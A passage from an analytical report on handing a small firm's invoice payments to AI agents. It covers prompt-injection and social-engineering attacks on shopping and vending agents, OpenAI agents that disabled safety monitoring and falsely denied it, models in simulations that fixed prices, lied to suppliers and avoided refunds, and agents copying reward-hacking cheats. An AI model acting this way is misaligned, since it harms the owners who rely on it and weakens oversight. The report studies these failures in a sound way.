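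A mandate also cannot prove that the recorded constraints match what the user asked for. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines someone who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer, the AI company and the payment service may all hold accurate records, yet nothing in them connects the charge to the original request. AP2 can partly make that connection by preserving the limits the user approved, but only if those limits include "do not buy".

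In AP2's security document, Google's designers call preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and rely on the constraints to contain the damage, according to Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. Louck and colleagues found that one of AP2's two sample shopping agents, the one for purchases that a person confirms, leaves the constraints empty.

Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight of them as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. This is good evidence that the attacks are possible, but not that criminals are using them. AP2 covers purchases from merchants, so an emailed invoice paid by bank transfer would normally fall outside it. The same gap exists there, because the bank checks who authorised the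 transfer, not how the agent chose the payee.

### How often the deception works

*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) reports the first published attack on AP2, a small test of a shopping agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the agent looked for basketball shoes, a command hidden in a product description made it rank the attacker's product first in all ten trials. In two of ten further trials, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data.

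Louck and colleagues ran a much larger set of attacks. On the cheap Gemini model that AP2's sample agents use by default, hidden commands made the agent look up another customer's payment methods in 90% of trials and corrupted the order in 56%. The lookup rate was 32% before the researchers twice reworded their attacks. A vendor that tries a few obvious tricks on its own agent will therefore probably underestimate the risk.

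They also tried false claims that contained no command, such as a statement that the cheaper of two products had been discontinued and replaced by the more expensive one. The table shows how often five of the models then recommended the more expensive product.

| Model | Developer | Misled by the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Google | 67.1% |
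| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1.2% |

The newer Flash-Lite model was about three times as easy to mislead as the older one, and Google's more expensive Pro model did little better. Claude Opus 5 tended to ask the merchant whether the cheaper product was really unavailable, or to avoid the unfamiliar brand.

Another of their tests comes closer to the packaging invoice. The merchant's text stated a false fact about the transaction itself, such as a higher price or a different payee. Nearly all the models put the false detail into the order without comment, and only Claude Opus 5 pointed it out to the user. (A list of allowed payees, checked outside the model, rejected all 634 of the redirected payments.)

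How the text reaches the agent also matters. Google's consumer assistant rejected a false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into a chat, but followed the claim in all 12 trials when the assistant fetched a web page containing the same sentence. A supplier's invoice is more like the web page, since it comes from outside and the agent opens it as part of the job.

These rates apply only once an agent has read a malicious text, so they are not the share of a firm's payments that would be misdirected. The tests involved shopping, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since. But even a 1.2% success rate matters when a criminal can easily make many attempts. If a criminal sent 100 false invoices and each had an independent 1.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 70%. Real attempts would not be independent,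 and an owner who noticed the first few could block the rest.

### A newsroom tests a vending machine

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put one of their AI-run vending machines in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal for three weeks. The agent, again named Claudius, started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Nearly 70 journalists joined its Slack channel, many hoping for free snacks.

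The first version of Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the head of data journalism, then invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, told Claudius it was breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave the console away. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either the limit failed or a person let the purchase through. By then the business was more than $1,000 in the red.

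Anthropic replaced this version with one that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and answered to the AI chief executive Seymour Cash. For a while it refused price cuts and special orders. Then Long sent it a forged company document and the minutes of an invented board meeting, at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour Cash, the two agents discussed it, and Seymour Cash gave in, so everything was free again.

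The manager was supposed to be a check on Claudius, but it had no better way than Claudius did of finding out who was on the board. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reported that an employee in Anthropic's office had similarly convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a new boss had been elected.

The newsroom test is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a business, because the journalists were competing to break the machine, nobody risked prosecution, and both models are now old. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the test, said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suspected the long conversations had filled the agent's context window, so that it lost track of its original goals.

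A better model would probably be harder to fool with a story about a Soviet vending machine. It might be no better at detecting a fraudulent email that appears to come from the owner, asks for an urgent payment and names the right supplier. If the agent can check the sender's identity only by reading more email, a criminal who controls the mailbox can fake that evidence too.

### Fraud against people

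Criminals were stealing company payments by email long before anyone used AI agents. In what the FBI calls business email compromise, a criminal impersonates a supplier or an executive, or takes over their email account, and persuades someone to send money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records 24,768 complaints in 2025, with losses of almost $3.05 billion. The FBI says only investment fraud cost victims more. Losses were about 10% higher than the $2.77 billion that Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report* gives for 2024.

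The average loss per complaint was about $123,000, which would take more than two thirds of the invented firm's cash. A few very large thefts raise that average, and victims may not report small losses. The security company SOCRadar notes that the FBI linked just over $30 million of the losses to criminals' use of AI. That is about 1%, though victims often can't tell whether AI wrote an email.

A more elaborate version cost the British engineering firm Arup about $25 million in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a confidential transaction, supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam at first, but a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues removed the doubt. They were deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, and the employee made a series of transfers to the criminals'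 accounts.

These cases show that people can be deceived at great cost, but not whether an AI agent is easier to deceive. The FBI counts successful frauds but not the false invoices that bookkeepers threw away, while researchers count successes in attacks they staged themselves. A fair comparison would send the same invoices to agents and to bookkeepers who did not know about the test.

The available evidence suggests that agents and people are fooled differently. White text on a white background can fool an agent but not an owner, who can't see it, while a deepfake video call can't fool an agent that only reads. Few employees would listen to 140 messages about being a Soviet vending machine, but an agent may do so without getting annoyed or warning a colleague. However, if the firm has set up the check, an agent can compare the account number on every invoice with the one on file without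 tiring.

Criminals can also practise on an agent, which would have been much harder to do with Arup's employee. Someone who knows which model a firm uses can test hundreds of wordings on their own copy, then send the best one to that firm and every other firm using the same model.

A plausible, visible statement on an invoice that a supplier has changed banks can mislead both an AI agent and the owner, so having the owner read the same invoice before approving the payment adds little protection. Phoning the supplier on a number already on file would expose the lie in either case.

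### Instructions read as permission

An agent can cause trouble even when nobody is trying to deceive it. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its own agents had weakened the company's monitoring for misbehaving AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the first case occurred on 3 October, when an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system. Someone had earlier told the agent not to send Slack messages. It applied this instruction to automatic alerts to the security team as well, and switched them off.

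The second agent, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, was moving a program and had existing code to copy. It removed the program's safety monitor to match that code, then told the user that it had not. OpenAI discovered this on 6 October. In both cases the agent considered whether to keep the safeguards and took a routine coding instruction as permission to weaken them.

OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). On that reading, the agents were trying too hard to finish the job, not trying to escape supervision. But OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet, and it is also testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had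 seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

A small firm could give similar instructions without noticing the danger. An owner going on holiday might tell the agent not to send any messages until Monday, and the agent might switch off the bank's fraud alerts. If asked to make the new supplier list match an old spreadsheet, the agent might remove a rule that holds payments to new accounts, because the spreadsheet had no such rule. The firm's financial loss would be much the same whether the agent was evasive or overzealous.

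The false denial is harder to excuse as eagerness. An owner who asks the agent whether the fraud alerts are still on could get the wrong answer, and would have to check the bank's settings to find out. We can't calculate an error rate from a handful of incidents without knowing how many similar jobs went well, but OpenAI's cases arose in the company's own work and did not depend on an outsider tricking the agent.

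### Dishonesty on the owner's behalf

In February 2026 Andon Labs reported how Claude Opus 4.6 behaved in its vending-machine simulation. The model's instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year, and it set what was then a record. When the test included rival machines, it organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied doing so months later.

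Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers as well. In an email described by the website Claude World, the model claimed to order more than 500 units a month exclusively from one supplier. It had also been buying from others, and the lie won it a 40% price cut. The business magazine Inc. reported that it promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then decided not to pay it. In its review of the year, the model listed avoiding refunds as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

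One defence of the model is that "whatever it takes" invites ruthless play, and that lying in a simulation is no worse than bluffing at poker. This has some force, because the suppliers and customers did not exist. But real owners give instructions such as "get the best price you can" and expect an employee to know that this doesn't include inventing quotes. An owner would have trouble noticing the lies, since they improve the bank balance.

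Later models have not become steadily more honest. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and found no other deception of the kind earlier models had shown. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had partly returned to the earlier behavior. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

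By September, Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games against rivals. Andon Labs found that Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model at the time or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up, so slips of memory did not count.

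The results also differ between models from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied in these tests, but GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods that they had forgotten to charge for. An owner who switched from Astra to the much cheaper Sol might get a less honest buyer.

Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 but sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". Andon Labs suspected that the model's long reasoning had crowded earlier information out of its memory, since it earned more when it reasoned less. That may explain part of the loss, but a firm choosing an agent to pay invoices should test its honesty separately from how easily it is deceived.

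### From vending machines to bookkeeping

A bookkeeping agent has less reason to lie than one that is trying to maximise a balance. If its job is to pay correct bills on time, a false quote doesn't help it do that. It has more reason to lie if the owner tells it to keep as much cash in the account as possible, because it could then delay paying the packaging company and invent an excuse.

A more likely form of dishonesty is false reporting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) lists pretending to have finished a task among the most common failures of the company's models. An AI keeping a firm's books could mark an account as reconciled when nobody has compared it with the bank statement. OpenAI found that extra training reduced how often its o3 model withheld or distorted relevant information in tests, from 13% to 0.4%. But it warned that the drop might partly reflect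 the model's growing ability to recognise a test.

That problem has since grown. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, internal evidence indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema notes that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse.

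The vending-machine results may understate how often an agent would lie to the real packaging company, because a model that expects to be graded may behave better than usual. They may also overstate it, because a model may be less careful when it thinks the people it deals with aren't real. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a refund because the customers were part of the simulation.

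## Whether human approval catches mistakes

An owner who doubts that an agent is honest or can resist fraud can insist on approving each payment. Approval prevents a loss only when the owner refuses a payment that the agent got wrong. When the agent is right, approval only delays the payment.

### Nine wrong payments a year

The invented firm makes 1,800 payments a year. Suppose its agent gets nine of them, or 0.5%, wrong. An owner who reviews every payment reads 199 correct ones for each wrong one. If the owner catches 60% of the errors, they stop 5.4 wrong payments a year on average and let 3.6 through. The chance of catching all nine is 0.6⁹, or about 1%.

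The outcome depends heavily on who reviews and what they see. Suppose an equally careful owner sees only the agent's summary of each payment. The agent misread something in six of the nine cases and repeats the mistake in its summary, so the owner can catch only the other three. The catch rates for the careless and tired reviewers below come from an experiment with software testers, described later in this section.

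| Reviewer | Wrong payments stopped | Wrong payments let through |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with the order and the bank details on file (catches 60%) | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Equally careful, with only the agent's summary | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Careless (catches 13.6%) | 1.2 | 7.8 |
| Tired, after many approvals (catches 5%) | about 0.5 | about 8.5 |

Even 60% may be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted. If the owner caught a third of the nine wrong payments, the other six would go through.

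A reviewer also stops some good payments. If the careful owner wrongly holds 1% of them, that is about 18 a year, more than three-quarters of all the payments held. Each mistaken hold makes a supplier wait for its money, and the owner may respond by holding fewer payments.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An owner makes the first kind of error by approving a new account number because the screen shows "matches order", and the second by missing a duplicate invoice because the agent gave no warning.

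One of the clearest experiments comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

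Training may not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and those whose ChatGPT advice contained planted errors reasoned significantly worse.

Other experiments found much weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples before seeing an AI's estimate. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and correct advice led them to fix a wrong one in 29. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. An owner who did the same would lose some of the benefit of a good agent by rejecting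 its correct advice.

Some of this disagreement probably comes from who took part in the studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias where specialists did tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the studies with stronger effects used online workers who had no stake in the answer and were paid to finish quickly. A bookkeeper who knows the firm's suppliers is more like the specialists, but an owner tapping "approve" between meetings may behave more like the online workers.

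### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem among users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. By default, the agent used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. Even a perfect reviewer at the invented firm would approve 99.5% of payments. The Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they think about some decisions, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

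Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An owner who reviewed the month's 150 payments in one evening would review the last 100 after passing that 50-request mark.

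The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, so people guarding their own money might do better. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these requests with an automatic check. But it recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to important systems.

### Errors too rare to notice

People also miss things more often when they seldom see them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At the invented firm, fewer than 1% of payments are wrong.

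People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, or because they get bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 images for a letter T and periodically asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses.

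A second reviewer may help less than it seems. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of those cells, and a majority vote among seven students did slightly worse than one student. Voting helps only if each person is more likely to be right than wrong.

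When a company requires two signatures, either person can refuse a payment, so two reviewers who each catch 49% of errors would together catch 74% (1 − 0.51²) if their mistakes were independent. If both skim the same screen expecting nothing to be wrong, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the figure will be closer to 49%. Each may also be less careful because the other is checking.

Most of these experiments involve searching pictures, which is harder than comparing two account numbers. Software that shows the account number on file beside the one on the invoice would remove much of the search. It wouldn't help with errors that don't affect the account number, such as an invoice for work that nobody did.

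### Watching an agent work

Two 2026 studies directly studied people overseeing AI agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to have an agent write short programs. Some programs contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, test it or question the agent.

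They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least one check of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks could not have exposed the defect.

In one task, the agent wrote a program to total a customer's charges, but the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Similarly, an owner who rereads an agent's explanation of an invoice repeats a check the agent has already passed, while phoning the supplier could reveal something new.

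People who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. A recent failure also seemed to help. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Only six people faced that sequence, so the drop may be partly due to chance, but it is consistent with attention fading as the agent succeeds.

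*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, of 12 people each, in which people still missed mistakes when they had better summaries of the work of an agent that could browse the web and run code. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though a person was overseeing the work. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

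The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The study had only 12 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

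Much of the wider evidence has a similar weakness. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on overseeing AI is mostly conceptual or based on controlled studies with artificial tasks. None of these experiments measured how many bad invoices a small firm's owner catches.

### What makes a review work

Doubts about human review predate today's AI agents. Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people often cannot carry out the oversight that rules require, and that such rules can therefore make a faulty system look acceptable. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covering 106 experiments, found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This average covers many kinds of task, and the newer studies give a clearer idea of when a reviewer helps.

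*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing an AI system's outputs alone does not reliably catch its errors. The reviewer needs evidence that the agent did not produce, such as a delivery note signed by whoever received the goods. It also helps to form a judgement before seeing the agent's. For example, an owner could look up what the goods should cost before opening the agent's recommendation.

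The reviewer's knowledge of the subject also matters. In the programming experiment, the seven most advanced participants fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who didn't. By analogy, a firm should choose a reviewer who knows its suppliers and prices over one who knows the software.

Refusing a payment must also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. A payment screen that requires one click to approve but a form to refuse creates the same problem.

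All of this takes time, so a person can review only a small number of cases this way. In the earlier example, 130 of the firm's monthly payments average $300 and the other 20 average $4,000. If errors are equally likely in both groups and the firm never recovers the money, the nine errors cost it $7,140 a year. If the owner spent five minutes on every payment and caught 60% of the errors, the firm would save about $4,280 a year for 150 hours of work, or $29 an hour. If the owner spent just under four minutes on each of the 20 large payments and caught the same share of errors, the firm would save $2,880 for 15 hours, or $192 an hour.

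The owner could instead use those 15 hours to glance at every payment for 30 seconds. The owner would have to catch 40% of the errors this way to save as much money. At the software testers' rate of 13.6%, the owner would save about $970. The comparison assumes that a slower look catches more errors, which the experiments suggest but do not prove for invoices. It also leaves out criminals who keep their invoices small to avoid attention.

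How much of an agent's work people need to check also depends on how well it picks out doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same reliability.

A firm can also test its reviewer by planting invoices it knows to be wrong. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that mixing in known targets made people better at finding the real ones, apparently because targets no longer seemed so rare. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones, so fake duplicates would not teach a bookkeeper to notice changed bank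 details. Two planted invoices a month would raise the share of bad ones from 0.5% to about 1.8%, and after a year the owner would have 24 results to estimate the catch rate from. The payment system would need to block the planted invoices in case the reviewer approves them.

### What an imperfect signature is still worth

Defenders of sign-off can accept these numbers and still want to keep it, because it may discourage fraud even if it catches few errors. Suppose an employee submits one fake invoice a month to an owner who catches 13.6% of them. If each review is independent, the employee has about a 17% chance (0.864¹²) of going a year undetected, and many people would not risk their job and a prosecution on those odds.

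The reviews would not really be independent, though. Once the owner has approved one invoice from a fake supplier, later ones look familiar and eventually routine. That helps explain how employee fraud can run for a year in firms where somebody signs the payments. Deterrence also depends on the employee believing that the owner reads what they sign, and the people who work with the owner are best placed to know whether that is true. It is weaker still against a criminal in another country, who has little to fear if an invoice is refused.

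A signature also records who approved the payment and when, which an auditor or a court can use. But it doesn't show how carefully that person checked the payment, and it may get them blamed for an error they could not have seen. The agent's log would show more about how the payment went wrong, and the firm can keep one whether or not anybody signs.

These are good reasons to keep some signatures, particularly on new suppliers and changes to bank details, where a dishonest employee has the most to gain. They are weaker reasons to sign 150 payments a month, because signatures will deter few people if everyone knows that nobody really checks the payments.

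### Using a second AI as the checker

Anthropic gave its automatic check the same dangerous commands that it had shown the 1,053 testers. The check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and did no worse in long sessions. The testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes were unrelated to the check's. Adding the testers' review to the automatic check would therefore have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

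An AI checker depends on looking at the evidence to catch mistakes. Lijo (2026) tested this in *Counting the Bandages* with short financial briefs, each giving three figures for each of three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. An AI reviewer could look up lines in the companies' published accounts. It caught none of the errors without look-ups, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine.

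Lijo then gave the reviewer drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When the reviewer was given the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts were wrong, it made no look-ups in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. Warning it that the stated rate was unverified hardly helped. Every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. This was a small study of one model, which had instructions on how to weigh the burden of checking against the harm of an error. The results suggest that a firm should require the comparison with the order and the bank details, rather than let the checker decide whether a trusted agent's work needs it.

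AI checkers have weaknesses too. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), one found 60% of 90 errors planted in research papers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI systems checking medical notes were much worse at noticing missing information than at verifying what was there. A checker might therefore confirm every line of an invoice but not notice that the delivery note is missing, unless the software requires one.

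The main objection to using a second AI is that it may share the first one's blind spots, as Project Vend's AI chief executive did. If a checker catches 90% of the agent's errors and its mistakes are independent of the agent's, an average of 0.9 of the nine wrong payments get through each year. But if four of the nine come from a weakness that both models have, such as reading a supplier's dates in the wrong order, the checker approves all four plus 10% of the other five, so an average of 4.5 get through. Testing the checker with planted errors won't reveal this weakness unless someone thinks to plant errors of that kind.

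A person who samples payments that the checker has passed can find some of these shared errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for an American food-assistance programme. When the AI detected fewer errors than expected, 17 jurisdictions reached the target error rate by reviewing only the cases it flagged, and 25 reached it when they also carried out ordinary review of the unflagged cases.

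Even a checker that almost never misses an error may not stop other agents from repeating one it does miss. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one wrong test that correct code always failed. The agents were told not to write code just to pass the test, and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

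In one of the 17 experiments, an AI reviewer running on the same model as the workers read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 workers who then saw it cheated too. Most of those 59 had probably learned a method from the code, regardless of its label. Models differed greatly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

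Agents have less reason to cheat when paying invoices, because an honest agent can usually pass the checks, whereas honest code in these experiments always failed. The danger is greater when a real bill can't pass. Suppose the delivery note for the packaging is missing, and one agent gets the bill paid by typing "received" on the form. If other agents can read that entry, they may do the same for packaging that never arrived.

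How agents share information affects how far such a habit spreads. Agents that saw an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that saw an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. A firm would probably reduce the copying by starting a new session for each invoice and keeping rejected entries where the paying agents can't read them. The person reviewing the month's payments should still be able to see those entries.

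## Whether directors may hand financial decisions to an AI

Company law generally lets directors delegate bill payment to other people, and probably to software, as long as they supervise it and can take it back. It is much stricter about decisions central to their own job, such as whether to sell the business. The details depend on where a company incorporates. Many large American companies choose Delaware, and courts in other states often follow Delaware rulings. Suppose the invented 12-person firm is a Delaware corporation whose only director is its owner.

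### Care and loyalty

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and with care when managing someone else's affairs. Directors owe this duty to the corporation, for the ultimate benefit of its stockholders.

The duty of care concerns how directors reach a decision. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, they need to review only the information material to the decision, but they must read it critically. Courts usually intervene only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A corporation's charter can also protect directors from paying damages for careless decisions.

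The charter cannot do this for breaches of loyalty. The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company and not to use their position for personal gain. It also forbids them to make the company break the law for profit. In Andon Labs' simulations, some models fixed prices with rivals. An owner who discovered that the firm's agent was doing this, and let it continue because it was profitable, would breach the duty of loyalty.

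A director can also use an AI to hide a conflict of interest. *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0* (Montagnani and Passador, 2026) describes a hypothetical director who adjusts a supplier-rating system to favour companies linked to the director's own investments, then presents the system's choices as neutral. The bookkeeper would see only that the preferred supplier had the highest score.

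### Delegating a task and abdicating the office

Section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* puts a corporation's business under the management or direction of its board. The word "direction" lets a board leave most of the work to officers and employees. Section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI agent cannot sit on the board. In 2014 a venture capital firm claimed to have appointed a program called Vital to its board, but Business Law Today notes that Vital had no vote and that a Delaware corporation could not have made it a director.

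Directors abdicate their office when they give up the judgment it requires of them. A 2024 Delaware court opinion, in a dispute over the investment bank Moelis, reviews decades of cases on where delegation ends and abdication begins. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2026 because the challenge came too late (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). The court did not decide whether the agreement took too much power from the board, so the older cases are still the best guide.

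| Case | What the board gave away | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Field v. Carlisle (1949) | An appraiser would set the terms of a share exchange, between a floor and a ceiling | Invalid: the directors had bound the company before seeing the appraisal |
| Clarke (1969) | Two officers would decide whether to sell all the company's assets, above a minimum price | Invalid: the officers' view of the company's interests might differ from the board's |
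| Canal Capital v. French (1992) | An outside firm managed the company's investments | Allowed: the board could cancel the contract at any time |
| Grimes v. Donald (1996) | A chief executive could leave with up to $20 million if the board interfered unreasonably | Allowed: the contract was unusual, but the board kept its freedom to act |
| Bally's (1997) | A management company ran the corporation's only casino, and the board needed a lawyer's opinion to end the contract | The stockholder's challenge could go ahead |

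Canal Capital is the case most like a payment agent. The manager decided how to invest the company's money, and the court accepted this because the board could dismiss the manager at any time. An owner who gives an agent the final say over routine bills, and can switch it off the same day, has a good argument that this is delegation. The argument would be weaker if the vendor's contract let the agent keep paying during a six-month notice period.

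Business Law Today warns that a board would break the rule against delegation if it relied solely on AI to make corporate decisions. The warning is probably right about running the whole company but too broad for decisions like paying an $840 packaging bill. The article quotes Canal Capital for the principle that directors may not delegate duties "at the heart" of management, but the court in that case upheld the delegation.

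Setting limits does not make it lawful for a board to delegate a central decision. The boards in Field and Clarke had set limits on price and still lost. By the same reasoning, the owner could not simply authorise an agent to sell the whole business to anyone who offered at least $2 million. Delaware's legislature later relaxed the rule for share issues and mergers. In those cases, a board may now approve a price that depends on outside facts, including another person's determination.

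Under Grimes, a board does not abdicate merely by making a choice that is expensive to undo. The court observed that a company that decides to make bricks has less freedom to make bottles. But a judge in the same litigation accepted that the cost of dismissing an executive might, in practice, take away the board's power. In 2023 another Delaware judge let such a claim proceed over a severance package worth up to $1 billion.

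A small firm could lose control of its agent even without signing such a contract. If nobody at the firm knows which bills are due or how to pay them, the owner may be entitled to switch off the agent but unable to do so without missing payroll.

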